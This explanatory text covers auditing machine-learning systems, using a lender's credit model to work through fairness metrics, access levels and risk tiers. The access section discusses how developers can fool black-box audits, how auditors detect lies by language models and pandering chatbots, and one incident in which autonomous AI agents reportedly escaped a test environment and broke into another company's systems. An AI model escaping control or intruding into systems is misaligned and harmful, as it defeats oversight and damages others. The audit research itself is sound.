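In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with what the organisation said it expected and complete the risk analysis. They draw up a mitigation plan with the engineers. The lender's engineers choose the repairs, and the auditors confirm only that the plan covers every finding, so that they don't later have to judge their own remedies. The records then go into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, which should let someone else reconstruct the main decisions. The audit report summarises that file.

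Some repairs don't require changing the model. For the smile detector, Raji and colleagues suggest training a new version on more varied faces, and also leaving the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on. They accept that the company may have to delay or cancel the child-abuse tool, partly because the team may be unable to make the repairs that such a risky use requires.

Repairs that involve the model can take several rounds. Koshiyama and colleagues describe mitigation techniques as additions to particular stages of model development, so the developers must retrain the model and the auditors must assess it again. The second assessment may reveal new faults that need more repairs. The auditors must test more than the part that failed, because a machine-learning model mixes all its data together. Raji and colleagues cite the engineers' phrase "Change Anything Change Everything"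 for this problem.

The lender's engineers make the form convert all income to monthly figures and rewrite the letters, without changing the model. They then trace the approval gap to the model's heavy reliance on years with one employer, and retrain it to give more weight to regular outgoings. The auditors test the repairs on 2,000 fresh applications, since the engineers could have fitted them to the old ones. The approval ratio rises to 0.83, which passes, but there are now 31 serious errors, or 1.55%. Some applicants enter their rent twice, once under "housing" and once under "bills". This mistake seldom changed a decision before, because the old model hardly used outgoings, but it often does in the new model.

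The engineers correct the form, remove the double entries from the training records and retrain the model again. On a third set of 2,000 applications, the auditors find 11 serious errors (0.55%) and a ratio of 0.82. They also recheck the refusal letters, because a retrained model refuses people for different reasons, and find that every letter gives a usable reason. The system now meets all three criteria.

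The loop is not guaranteed to end this way, so the lender would be wise to set a limit in advance, perhaps three rounds. After that, the loan officers keep doing the job themselves and the project goes back to scoping.

### The release gate

A release gate is a decision point where a system must meet set conditions before it goes into use. In the framework of Raji and colleagues, the audit informs this decision, but the organisation's leadership makes it and the auditors have no veto. A manager with a launch date to meet could therefore overrule them. The lender has reduced this danger by agreeing before the tests what would happen if the system failed, so a manager would have to break a written rule to release a failing system.

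A system that passes the three criteria may still pose other risks. To investigate the charity's question, the auditors telephone 300 past borrowers who repaid in full, and six admit that they fell behind on the rent to do it. The true number may be higher, since people don't like to discuss arrears with a lender. No criterion covers this finding, so the auditors can't pass or fail the system on it. They report it, and the managers have to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the managers approve the release on condition that the lender asks new borrowers the same question, the record should state who decided this and why.

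The approval should also name the exact versions of the model, the form and the letters. If an engineer adjusts the model the day after approval, the lender will release a system that nobody has audited. Raji and colleagues point out that AI teams usually work in quick cycles, which makes their work harder to audit than the more orderly projects of aerospace.

### The fullest audit and the lightest

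Not every system needs every audit step. Koshiyama and colleagues sketch one sequence for auditors with full access to a system and another for auditors who see only the process of building it. They offer both as ideas for further work, not as tested procedures.

The most complete audit starts with interviews in which the business and development teams explain the system's goals and context. The auditor then examines the system in depth with its developers. The report, rebuilding and second audit follow, much as they did at the lender.

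The lightest audit begins with a self-assessment by the development team. The team then receives recommendations based on the project's stage and its most important risks. The audit ends with a document that may set checkpoints for later assessment. It doesn't include an outside examination of the model or a second audit to confirm that the team followed the recommendations.

The lighter sequence costs far less and can begin while the design is still easy to change, but it depends on what the developers already know. At the lender, the form team would have truthfully reported that applicants could choose how to state their income, and the model team would have reported that the model used monthly figures, but neither would have reported a fault. The sequence also has no pass-or-fail step, so an organisation that uses it before release must add one. Whether a system can safely rely on the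 lighter sequence depends on the harm the system could cause.

### How public audit offices examine a model

National audit offices, which check how governments spend money and run services, have developed a method that draws on ordinary project auditing. The offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint white paper on machine learning, with a catalogue of questions for auditors. The AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020) dates the first edition to 24 November 2020, and the Norwegian office, Riksrevisjonen, records a 2023 update in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*. The German office, the Bundesrechnungshof, writes in its *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that the five drew on pilot audits, research and their experience with conventional software.

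The questions start with management. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom, chief data scientist of the Norwegian office's innovation lab, suggests asking whether the agency had a clear goal and whether anyone can maintain the model once the outside consultants leave. The auditors then examine the data, checking, for instance, that developers didn't build and test the model on the same records, which would inflate its measured performance. An auditor with enough technical knowledge can also try to reproduce the model from its documentation, or train other models for comparison to see whether the agency had good reason to choose a complicated one.

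The offices differ on how much technical skill auditors need. Beckstrom thinks that auditors don't necessarily need highly specialised knowledge, provided that the agency has good documentation and staff who understand the model. Britain's National Audit Office, in *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, expects auditors to understand common coding languages, use suitable software and know the basics of cloud services. Both can be right, since rebuilding a model takes more technical skill than reading a project plan. The British office also describes a failure that auditors can find without coding, in which the officials who will use a model don't tell its developers what they need and the model ends up slowing routine work.

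The catalogue has since broadened. The National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*, which the British office produced with its four partners and Brazil, sets out expectations from governance and data through to live operation, including evaluation before deployment and *change control* (rules for approving alterations to a system). A helper tool lists the controls and evidence that auditors should expect to see. Agencies can read the catalogue too, so they can prepare the evidence during development instead of searching for it when the auditors arrive.

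Government practice seems to lag behind this advice. For EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), twelve public audit offices, mostly European, compared how well their governments had prepared for AI. They found that monitoring and evaluation were not consistently part of government projects, and that performance measures often focused on efficiency. They recommended checks before deployment "where appropriate". The audit didn't test individual models, so it provides little evidence of whether systems already in use work properly.

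### What an audit before release can't know

The best reason to audit early is that the lender can correct a mistake before it hurts anyone. Changing how the form handles income might take an engineer a few days. After release, the lender would also have to find everyone the error had affected and reconsider their applications. Some applicants wrongly refused would already have taken more expensive loans elsewhere, and some wrongly approved would be in debt they couldn't afford. Raji and colleagues write that faults in a live system can also be difficult or impossible to trace to their source.

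The disadvantage of auditing before deployment is that nobody has yet used the system for a real decision. Developers idealise how people will use it, and Raji and colleagues cite large gaps between intended and actual use in criminal justice and web journalism. Applicants may learn which answers lead to approval. Staff may start using the score to set interest rates, which the statement of intention forbids. Next year's applicants may differ from those in the old records.

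The reviewers also could not tell from the lender's tests whether the people the system approved would repay. They could judge only whether it applied the lender's rules correctly to 2,000 applications. With a three-year loan, the lender may need up to three years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants the system refused would have repaid.

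## What auditors test and how much access they need

The lender's auditors found faults by running applications through the whole system and reading the results. Other tests measure the model more directly, and Koshiyama and colleagues group these under four properties: performance and robustness, fairness, explainability, and privacy. They chose these properties as the most mature and impactful criteria from an engineering point of view. The list is therefore weighted towards what engineers already know how to measure, and a model could do well on all four while still predicting the wrong thing.

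### Performance and robustness

Performance is how well the model does its job on ordinary cases. The usual measure is the *expected loss*:

Expected loss = E[ L(y, f(x)) ]

Here x is what an applicant put on the form, f(x) is the model's decision, and y is what happened to the loan. L is the penalty for a wrong decision, and E means the average over everybody who might apply, so the expected loss is the average penalty per applicant. Testers can't test every possible applicant, so they estimate this average from past cases that they kept out of the training data.

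Suppose that, well before the audit, the lender's engineers tried an early version of the model on 1,000 old loans from a recession year, when unusually many borrowers failed to repay. The model would have refused 108 people who repaid and approved 48 who didn't. If every mistake counts as 1, the expected loss is 156 divided by 1,000, or 0.156. If an unpaid loan counts five times as much as a refused good borrower, it rises to 0.348. The choice of penalty changes the result, so it belongs in the audit criterion.

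Robustness is how well the model copes with unusual inputs and with tampering. One test looks for the worst result that a small change to the input could cause:

Worst-case loss = E[ max L(y, f(x + δ)) ], taking the maximum over every δ in Δ(x)

Here δ (delta) is a small change to the application, and Δ(x) is the set of changes the tester allows, including no change. For each applicant, the tester finds the allowed change that produces the largest loss, then averages those losses across all applicants. The lender's engineers might let the stated income move by 2% either way. If that could turn 40 correct decisions into mistakes, those decisions depend on how people round their pay, and the worst-case loss is 0.196, compared with 0.156 on the original forms.

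### Explainability and privacy

An explanation can cover a single decision or the model as a whole. To test the explanation for a single decision, the auditor can change the application so that the stated reason no longer applies. If a refusal letter gives the reason "Your repayments would exceed a third of your income", the auditor reduces the loan until the repayments are below a third and resubmits the application. If the system still refuses it, the letter's explanation was incomplete.

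To find out which answers matter most to the model as a whole, testers can shuffle one answer, such as income, among all the applicants and measure how much worse the model does. A large drop means that the model relies heavily on that answer. Koshiyama and colleagues show such a test on a mortgage model that didn't use the applicant's sex as an input. Income and loan amount still mattered considerably more for women than for men, which a single chart for all applicants would have hidden.

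A common privacy test is *membership inference*, in which the auditor checks whether the model's output reveals that a particular person's record was in the training data. The auditor runs the model on the records of past borrowers who were in the data and of similar people who weren't. If the model's predictions are noticeably more confident for the past borrowers, an outsider could use its scores to find out who had borrowed from the lender.

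### One model, two fairness results

Fairness has many competing formulas, and they can disagree about the same model. The 1,000 old loans divide into two groups of equal size:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Applicants** | 500 | 500 |
| **Repaid** | 320 | 250 |
| **Approved by the model** | 300 | 210 |
| **Approved by the model and repaid** | 272 | 190 |

The simplest tests compare approval rates, which are 0.60 for group A and 0.42 for group B. In the formulas, P(approved | A) is the probability that the model approves a person, given that the person belongs to group A:

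Difference in approval rates = P(approved | A) − P(approved | B) = 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18

Ratio of approval rates = P(approved | B) ÷ P(approved | A) = 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

If the two rates were equal, the difference would be 0 and the ratio would be 1.

The *average odds difference* also takes account of who repaid. It needs two rates for each group. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good borrowers whom the model approves, which is 272/320 = 0.85 in group A and 190/250 = 0.76 in group B. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad borrowers whom the model approves, which is 28/180 = 0.156 in group A and 20/250 = 0.08 in group B. The formula takes the gap between the groups on each rate and averages the two gaps:

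Average odds difference = ½ × [ (FPR(A) − FPR(B)) + (TPR(A) − TPR(B)) ] = ½ × [ 0.076 + 0.09 ] = 0.083

If the lender allows a difference of up to 0.1, the model fails on approval rates but passes on average odds. It also fails the four-fifths test, because 0.70 is below 0.8.

The results differ because group A repaid more often. On these loans, a model that made no mistakes would approve 64% of group A and 50% of group B. Its average odds difference would be 0, but it would fail both approval tests, with a difference of 0.14 and a ratio of 0.78. Some people would conclude that the approval tests are unreasonable. Others would reply that group B may have repaid less often because of past discrimination, and that the average odds difference does not correct for this. Koshiyama and colleagues note that no algorithm can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. The lender therefore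 has to choose its measure and limit before the test. Otherwise it could publish the 0.083 and leave out the 0.18.

Another weakness of the average odds difference is that the two differences it averages can cancel out. If group A's false positive rate were 0.2 higher than group B's and its true positive rate 0.2 lower, the result would be zero, even though the model treated the groups very differently. Auditors should look at each difference separately.

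The names of these measures are also easy to confuse. Koshiyama and colleagues (2024) call one formula the "statistical parity difference", but it appears to be a ratio, dividing one group's approval rate by the other's. Elsewhere they give −0.1 and 0.1 as example limits for statistical parity, which make sense only for a difference. Anyone who applied those limits to the ratio would reject a model that approves both groups at the same rate, because its ratio is 1. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the toolkit paper they cite for the measure, calls the ratio "disparate impact" and gives its ideal value as 1, compared with 0 for its other measures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) also writes statistical parity as a difference. An audit criterion should therefore spell out the calculation, including which group comes first.

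### When nobody knows who would have repaid

Calculating the average odds difference requires repayment records, and the lender has none for applicants its loan officers refused. The test on the 1,000 old loans therefore doesn't cover those applicants.

A lender's records can lack outcomes for most applicants. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. Of the people it accepted, 169 defaulted, but nobody knows how many of the 5,780 rejected applicants would have. Lenders often try to estimate this, a practice known as *reject inference*. The paper argues that the bank's data can't establish what the estimate is supposed to correct. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a paper on credit scoring, states that missing outcomes impair both the training and the evaluation of a model, so they affect auditors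 as well as developers.

Auditors can't detect a gap in true positive rates between two groups by using data only on approved applicants. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the measured gap is then always zero. Everyone in the calculation was approved, so the system appears to have approved 100% of the good borrowers in both groups, however many others it wrongly refused.

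Predictions that stand in for the missing outcomes can also distort the comparison, even when they are equally wrong for both groups. Suppose the system refuses 40% of group A and 58% of group B, and the predictions overstate repayment among refused applicants by 10 percentage points in each group. The estimated repayment rate is then 4 points too high for group A and 5.8 points too high for group B, so the gap between the groups looks 1.8 points smaller than it is.

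Approval rates need no repayment data, so the lender can measure them across all applicants. This is a good practical reason for the criterion the lender chose, the approval ratio, but it doesn't make the ratio a better definition of fairness.

### How improving one property can worsen another

Suppose the lender wants the early version to pass the four-fifths test, and the law allows a lower cut-off score for group B. The model must approve 30 more people from that group. They have lower scores than the people it already approves, so perhaps 12 of them repay and 18 are left with a debt they can't repay. The ratio rises to 0.80, but the number of mistakes rises from 156 to 162. If an unpaid loan counts five times as much as a refused good borrower, the expected loss rises from 0.348 to 0.426.

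Koshiyama and colleagues suggest handling this conflict by plotting many versions of a model on a chart of bias against performance and marking the acceptable limits. In their example, bias must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and performance must be at least 0.53, which leaves only three versions to choose from. They recommend setting the limits with the business and the system's users, and by looking at standards and regulations in the field.

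Koshiyama and colleagues think the trade-off between explainability and accuracy is less simple than people often say. Simple models are easier to understand and complex ones tend to predict better, but a simple model can be the most accurate one if developers process the data heavily beforehand. Its inputs may then be so different from what people wrote on the form that nobody can explain a decision to them.

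Making a model easier to explain can help or harm privacy. In another of their examples, dropping the less important variables cuts the total from 20 to 8, so the model is easier to explain and needs less personal data. They warn that this could also make the model or its data easier to reverse-engineer.

The conflict between privacy and fairness is harder to avoid. A lender that never asks about ethnicity has less sensitive data to lose, but it can't compare its approval rates for different ethnic groups. It could guess each applicant's ethnicity from other details, but this introduces errors. Cen and Alur point out that New York's rules for bias audits of hiring tools don't allow such guesses.

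### Seven levels of access

Auditors can run only the tests that their access permits. Koshiyama and colleagues divide access into seven levels, rather than the usual two of "black-box" (queries only) and "white-box" (everything). Each level includes everything the levels below it allow. The table applies the seven levels to the lender, and its last column follows from what auditors cannot access at each level.

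| Level | What the auditor gets | What this newly allows | What stays undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Process** | Documents, checklists and developers' answers | Checking how the team built the system | How the model behaves |
| **2. Model ("black-box")** | Queries with invented applications | Trying to provoke failures and seeing which answers matter | How decisions fall on real applicants |
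| **3. Inputs** | The applications used in training and validation | Approval rates by group, membership inference | Whether the decisions were right |
| **4. Outcomes ("grey-box")** | Records of who repaid | Expected loss, average odds difference, accuracy of explanations | Whether the results depend on fragile settings |
| **5. Parameters** | The ability to adjust the model's internal settings | Checking how stable the results are when settings change | What training rewarded |
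| **6. Learning goal** | The formula that training optimised | Retraining, stress tests, measuring bias against loss | Whether the type of model was a poor choice |
| **7. Everything ("white-box")** | The type of model and all its details | Reviewing the choice of model, detailed advice on repairs | Facts that nobody recorded |

An auditor needs level 3 access to calculate the lender's approval ratio and level 4 access to calculate the average odds difference. Koshiyama and colleagues place credit scoring at level 4. Even with level 7 access, an auditor can't tell whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

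The scale measures access to the model, which is only part of the system. An auditor with level 7 access to the model alone would probably have missed the lender's income error, but someone using only the online form could have found it in minutes by entering the same pay in two ways.

Researchers also define "white-box" access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for full access to the model's internals. It uses "outside-the-box" access for the training data, source code, documents and internal test results, which can help auditors decide what to look for. Koshiyama and colleagues include the training data in their white-box level. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor saw.

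### What queries can and can't show

Cen and Alur argue that an auditor must at least be able to query the finished model, which they compare to crash-testing a car. The same training data, training procedure or design can produce many different models, so none of these is enough to show how the released model behaves. By this standard, level 1 on its own isn't enough for a meaningful audit, although Koshiyama and colleagues consider it suitable for some low-risk uses.

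Documents can still reveal a bad decision. Cen and Alur recall that around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the formula might have asked about the weighting earlier.

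Auditors can prove a fault by querying a system more easily than they can rule one out. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, imagine a flight-search site whose operator says it lists the cheapest flights first. An auditor who finds one expensive flight above a cheaper one has disproved the claim. If hundreds of searches turn up nothing, the auditor has only a statistical guarantee, because no one could try every possible search.

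Casper and colleagues describe other limits of auditing through queries alone. Developers who know the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations based only on queries often fail to identify which inputs caused a decision. When an auditor does find a fault, queries reveal little about how to repair it.

Access to the internals helps with some of this, because the auditor can calculate which small change to an input would do the most damage. This is much more efficient than trying changes one by one. Casper and colleagues also describe a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can only collect conversations in which it doesn't seem to pander. If an auditor tests the numbers the chatbot computes internally and can't determine from them whether the user is conservative or liberal, that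 is stronger evidence that it won't pander. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect, and that some of the best attacks on language models still come from people writing prompts by hand.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much extra access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and the auditor's size.

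In one task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Seeing the model's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the auditor's network was reasonably large. This is expected, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

Another task was to catch a developer who cheats by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect, auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer added another 0.06, and the first layer another 0.05. Even an auditor who saw every layer would therefore have averaged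 roughly 0.7 and often been fooled.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while one with no internal layers and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. But the auditors had learned from only one kind of lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on kinds they hadn't seen.

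These results come from three tasks, and the first two used small models with five inputs and artificial data, so the exact figures won't carry over to a real lender. The main pattern probably will, so the lender would learn more about its approval ratio by testing more applications than by studying the model's internals.

In 2024, Cen and Alur wrote that black-box audit results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, although they listed manipulation among the problems still to solve. The cheating experiment shows that this guarantee holds only if the company answers honestly. An outside auditor who sends applications to the lender's own server can't be sure from the decisions alone that the answers are honest. It would be safer if the auditor ran a copy of the model independently and the lender then deployed exactly that copy.

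### Why companies restrict access, and what can be done

Companies have several reasons for keeping auditors out. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that they are becoming more secretive about data and model design to protect their competitive advantage. Training data may also contain personal information. Security is another concern. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary query access to extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

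The law sometimes supports these limits. Cen and Alur cite the California Consumer Privacy Act, which says its section on risk assessments doesn't require a business to divulge trade secrets. Companies have also argued that deeper access isn't useful. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

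Outside investigators can have very limited access to an AI company's systems. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

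Other industries give auditors more access. Davis and colleagues observe that companies in many fields let auditors examine their systems despite concerns about intellectual property, and they cite a medical device programme that gives regulators full access to the audited systems. In AI, nearly 75% of the audits they reviewed took an internal approach. They think restricted access may explain why developers and managers play such a large part in these audits.

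Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards. One technical safeguard is an interface that lets auditors run their own tests on the model's internals while the model stays on the company's servers. The interface needs careful design, because some combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the model. For physical security, auditors can work in a secure room at the company, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. The legal safeguards, taken from financial auditing, include confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own staff may be a bigger risk to its secrets than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire AI researchers from one another.

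Auditors can be given only the access their work requires. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that general auditors read policies and governance records, while technical evaluators examine the model in a room with no outside network and no way to export data. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving access to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise information that the company can't share directly.

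Trade secrets hardly limit the lender's internal auditors, because the auditors already work for the company. Their main duty is to protect applicants' data, for example by removing names before testing. Trade secrets would be more of an obstacle if the lender bought its model from a supplier that allowed only queries.

In that case, the burden of proof would matter. Cen and Alur point out that a company gains by withholding evidence if the audit presumes its system compliant until the auditor proves otherwise, but has a reason to provide evidence if the audit presumes the system non-compliant. The lender could write the second presumption into its contract, so that a supplier loses the sale if it won't share enough data to test the approval ratio.

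## Risk tiers and the audit each tier calls for

Whether the lender should turn down a supplier that won't share its data depends on how the lender will use the model. A few hours of test queries might be enough if the model only chose which borrowers got a payment reminder, but loan decisions call for more. Governments and researchers have tried to turn this judgement into a rule by sorting systems into *risk tiers*, each with its own audit requirements. Their schemes differ, so the lender's model can be medium risk under one and high risk under another.

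### The parts of decision risk

*Decision risk* combines how likely a system's decisions are to cause harm, how severe the harm would be, how many people are exposed, whether anyone can undo the harm, and how far people depend on the decision or can contest it.

At the error rate in the lender's last round of tests, about 55 of every 10,000 applicants would get the wrong decision. A model repeats the same mistake with everyone it applies to, as the lender's did with weekly and yearly incomes, while a loan officer who misreads payslips affects only the applicants he handles.

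Wrongly approving a loan can do more harm than wrongly refusing one. An applicant who is wrongly refused may pay more for credit elsewhere, but can complain, and the lender can reopen the application within days. If the loan is wrongly approved, the borrower may struggle with the debt for three years and lose a home, which the lender can't give back. Borrowers are also unlikely to contest an approval, so a lender that judged its risk from complaints would hear mostly about wrong refusals.

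How much an applicant depends on a lender's decision is partly outside the lender's control. A refusal matters less to an applicant who can try four other lenders. But if all five lenders buy the same model from one supplier, the applicant may get the same wrong answer from each.

### Grading by sector or by use

The quickest way to assign a tier is by sector, with everything in healthcare, transport, energy and sensitive public services such as asylum counted as high risk. Koshiyama and colleagues object that this would include a simple chatbot that books medical appointments, which the cost of compliance could make uneconomic. They also fear it would discourage medical systems that carry serious risks but could save many lives.

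The European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI proposed grading risk by both sector and use. A system would count as high-risk only if it was in a high-risk sector and its use was also risky. Hospital appointment scheduling, the white paper's example, would normally fall outside the high-risk class. The objection to grading by sector alone is still a good one.

Grading by use means asking whether a specific application could cause injury, death or other significant damage. It separates the lender's reminder texts from its loan refusals, although both belong to the financial sector. But unintended consequences are hard to assess, as Koshiyama and colleagues point out. Suppose patients start typing their symptoms into the booking chatbot, and it offers someone with chest pain an appointment in three weeks. The chatbot is now doing triage, a much riskier use than its designers intended.

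Koshiyama and colleagues respond by dividing risks into known and unknown, and into technical and non-technical. Bias, for example, is a known technical risk, and staff losing their skills is an unknown non-technical one. They would use audits and impact assessments for the known risks and red teaming for the unknown ones. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't determine which tier a system belongs in when its main risks are unknown. A cautious organisation would grade the uses it can reasonably foresee as well as the one it intends. For the lender, that includes staff using the score to set interest rates.

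### More access for more risk

Koshiyama and colleagues suggest four steps, in which the auditor sees more of the system as the risk rises:

| Risk | What the auditor gets | Oversight needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Checklists and self-assessment forms | None |
| **Low to medium** | Queries to the model | Little |
| **Medium** | Partial access, with input data and real outcomes | Some |
| **Medium to high** | Full access | Full |

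They add a separate rule about release. Developers of a low-risk application should go ahead, while developers of a medium-risk one should provide more information and mitigate the risks. A high-risk application should go through a review before the organisation deploys it.

The scheme has no method for deciding whether a risk is low, medium or high. Koshiyama and colleagues offer the four steps as an idea for future work, to help executives and regulators who lack the technical knowledge to choose an audit. They would still have to judge the risk themselves, which is probably harder than choosing the audit.

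Their list of typical applications helps a little. It puts sales forecasting at checklist access, cyber security at query access, credit scoring at partial access and self-driving vehicles at full access. Recruitment falls between query and partial access, and facial recognition between partial and full access, so neither fits a single step. The list also reflects how much a company would have to disclose, so a system's position on it doesn't depend on risk alone.

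A law can settle how much access auditors get. Koshiyama and colleagues read the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, including those that reach the most people, as requiring access only to a platform's processes, the lowest of their seven levels. They put New York City's law on hiring tools at level 4, where auditors can see real outcomes. That looks one level too high, because the New York audits compare selection rates between groups, which needs only level 3 on the same scale.

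### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government assigns tiers with a questionnaire. Departments must complete it for any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision, such as whether someone gets a benefit. The questionnaire is the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees how departments follow the rules on automated decisions. The current version, from May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

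Answers to the risk questions can earn up to 169 points: 55 for the data, 52 for the impact on people, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The questions on impact cover rights, health, economic interests, and how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. Answers about mitigation can earn up to 77 points. If a department gets at least 80% of those, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level:

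| Level | Score | Typical impact | Peer review | Who may make the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and easily reversible | None | The system | Assistant deputy minister |
| **II** | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | The system | Assistant deputy minister |
| **III** | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse, possibly ongoing | At least one expert | A human | Deputy head of the department |
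| **IV** | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and permanent | At least two experts and two independent reports | A human | Treasury Board |

The impact descriptions and the last two columns follow the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which contains draft amendments to the binding rules. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the amended directive to 24 June 2025. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a human decision and senior approval at the top two levels, but no special approval at the lower two.

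A department's own staff fill in the questionnaire, so the peer review is an important check on their answers. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers first compare the answers with the evidence. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them, because the system's level determines its requirements. Reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience and must declare conflicts of interest, which can include payment for the review. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. The department publishes the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use.

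A peer review is lighter than the audit the lender carried out. Reviewers should see the model where possible, but they don't necessarily reproduce its results. A higher level brings more reviewers and more senior approval, but no fixed increase in access. Level I requires no peer review. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system that sorts and triages large data sets reports a score of 30, which put the system at Level I. The assessment was completed with an older version of the questionnaire. The department didn't have to notify people in advance or involve a human directly in the system's decisions, but it had to publish a general explanation of the system's role in them.

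The points system lets outsiders see how a department reached its level, because the department must publish the results. But the weighting means that severe harm doesn't guarantee a high level. A system with full marks for its impact on people and for the type of decision would have 60 points. If it scored nothing elsewhere, that would be only 36% of the maximum, or Level II, even if the harm were irreversible. Real systems will usually score some points elsewhere.

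The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On risk questions, a department that has never looked into how its supplier collected the training data could therefore come out at a lower level than one that looked and found a problem. Giving unknown answers to these questions the highest score would be safer, and would give departments a reason to find out.

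The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the directive to administrative decisions, so the rules don't apply to a private lender. By analogy, the lender would fall near the boundary between Levels II and III, since a refusal is probably reversible but an unaffordable loan can do lasting damage. Suppose its answers earned 88 points, or 52%. That would be Level III, where a human must make every final decision, so the lender couldn't let the model decide as planned. If the lender also earned at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the deduction would lower its score to 74.8, or 44%, which is Level II, and the model could decide. The peer review would be the same at both levels, even though the deduction had removed a major safeguard, the human final decision.

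### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns tiers mainly by listing uses. It bans some outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Among the systems it permits, it sets the heaviest requirements for *high-risk* ones. These include stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Some other systems are subject to disclosure requirements. For example, a chatbot's provider must generally make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act sets few specific requirements for the remaining systems and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

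Annex III distinguishes between systems within the same sector. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Some listed systems are also exempt if they do a narrow procedural task or otherwise pose no significant risk, but this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so the lender couldn't use it. The booking chatbot would normally be subject only to the duty of disclosure.

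Before release, the provider of a high-risk system must show through a *conformity assessment* that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Under the Act as adopted, providers of most Annex III systems do this assessment themselves. They check their quality management and technical documentation, then sign a declaration. Outside assessors, known as *notified bodies*, mainly assess certain biometric systems and products whose own safety laws already require outside assessment. Providers of biometric systems can often choose self-assessment if they have fully applied the relevant European standards.

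Credit scoring is among the uses that providers assess themselves. The lender built its own model, so it would be the provider, and its risk department could carry out the assessment. The lender would also have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, again without needing an outside assessor.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes its changes as the first formal amendments to the Act. The National Law Review gives the new date for Annex III systems, including credit assessment, as 2 December 2027. For AI embedded in regulated products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The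 postponement didn't affect the bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025.

One reason for the delay is that companies still need the technical standards that will explain how to comply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that once the EU publishes these in its Official Journal, a provider that follows them will have a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities will presume it meets the matching duties. The standards matter for self-assessment because a lender that checks itself against a broad duty to be accurate can easily judge itself too generously, and defined tests would make that harder.

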